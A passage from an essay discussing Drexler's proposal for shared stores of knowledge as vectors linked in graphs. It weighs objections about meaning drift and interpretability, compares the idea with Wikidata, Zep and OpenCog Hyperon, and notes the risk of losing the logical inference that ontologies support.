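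A commenter on the post objected that neither it nor the 2021 paper mentions drift, although meanings shift both in languages and in neural representations. The objection is serious because a vector has meaning only relative to the model that produced it. Training a new model can change the meaning of every direction in the space, as it did for word vectors from different decades, and the old entries would then have to be translated or replaced. An ontology's editors can give the new definition of "planet" its own identifier and leave the old one unchanged. A store of vectors would need something similar, such as a record of the model and date for each entry.

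Another commenter doubted that the graphs would make AI systems easier to understand, arguing that if a system limited to simple graphs could still do everything an unrestricted one can, the complexity must have moved elsewhere in the system. Drexler replied that opaque networks would still supply skills such as conversation, while most knowledge could be kept in the shared store. That answers part of the objection, but the vectors in the store would also be hard to interpret. An editor could replace a node's vector without being able to tell exactly what the old one meant.

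Drexler wrote in 2021 that there is no sharp line between QNRs and existing combinations of vectors and graphs, and that QNRs are therefore "arguably" already in use. The Wikidata Embedding Project combines vectors with a graph, but its vectors only help people and programs find items, and the facts remain in triples. Zep's memory likewise uses embeddings for search and stores its facts in words. Neither system lets machines record new knowledge in vectors for other machines to read, which is the central idea of Drexler's proposal. A commenter on Drexler's post suggested that OpenCog Hyperon, an AI project led by Ben Goertzel, is similar.

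Anyone who builds such a store must also preserve the inferences that make ontologies useful. In the survey *Extending Ontologies* (2024, updated 2026), Hila finds that knowledge graphs combined with language models' vectors tend to lose their logical structure. If "capital" and "city" are represented only as nearby vectors, a program can guess that Santiago is a city, but it can no longer prove it from the rule that every capital is a city.
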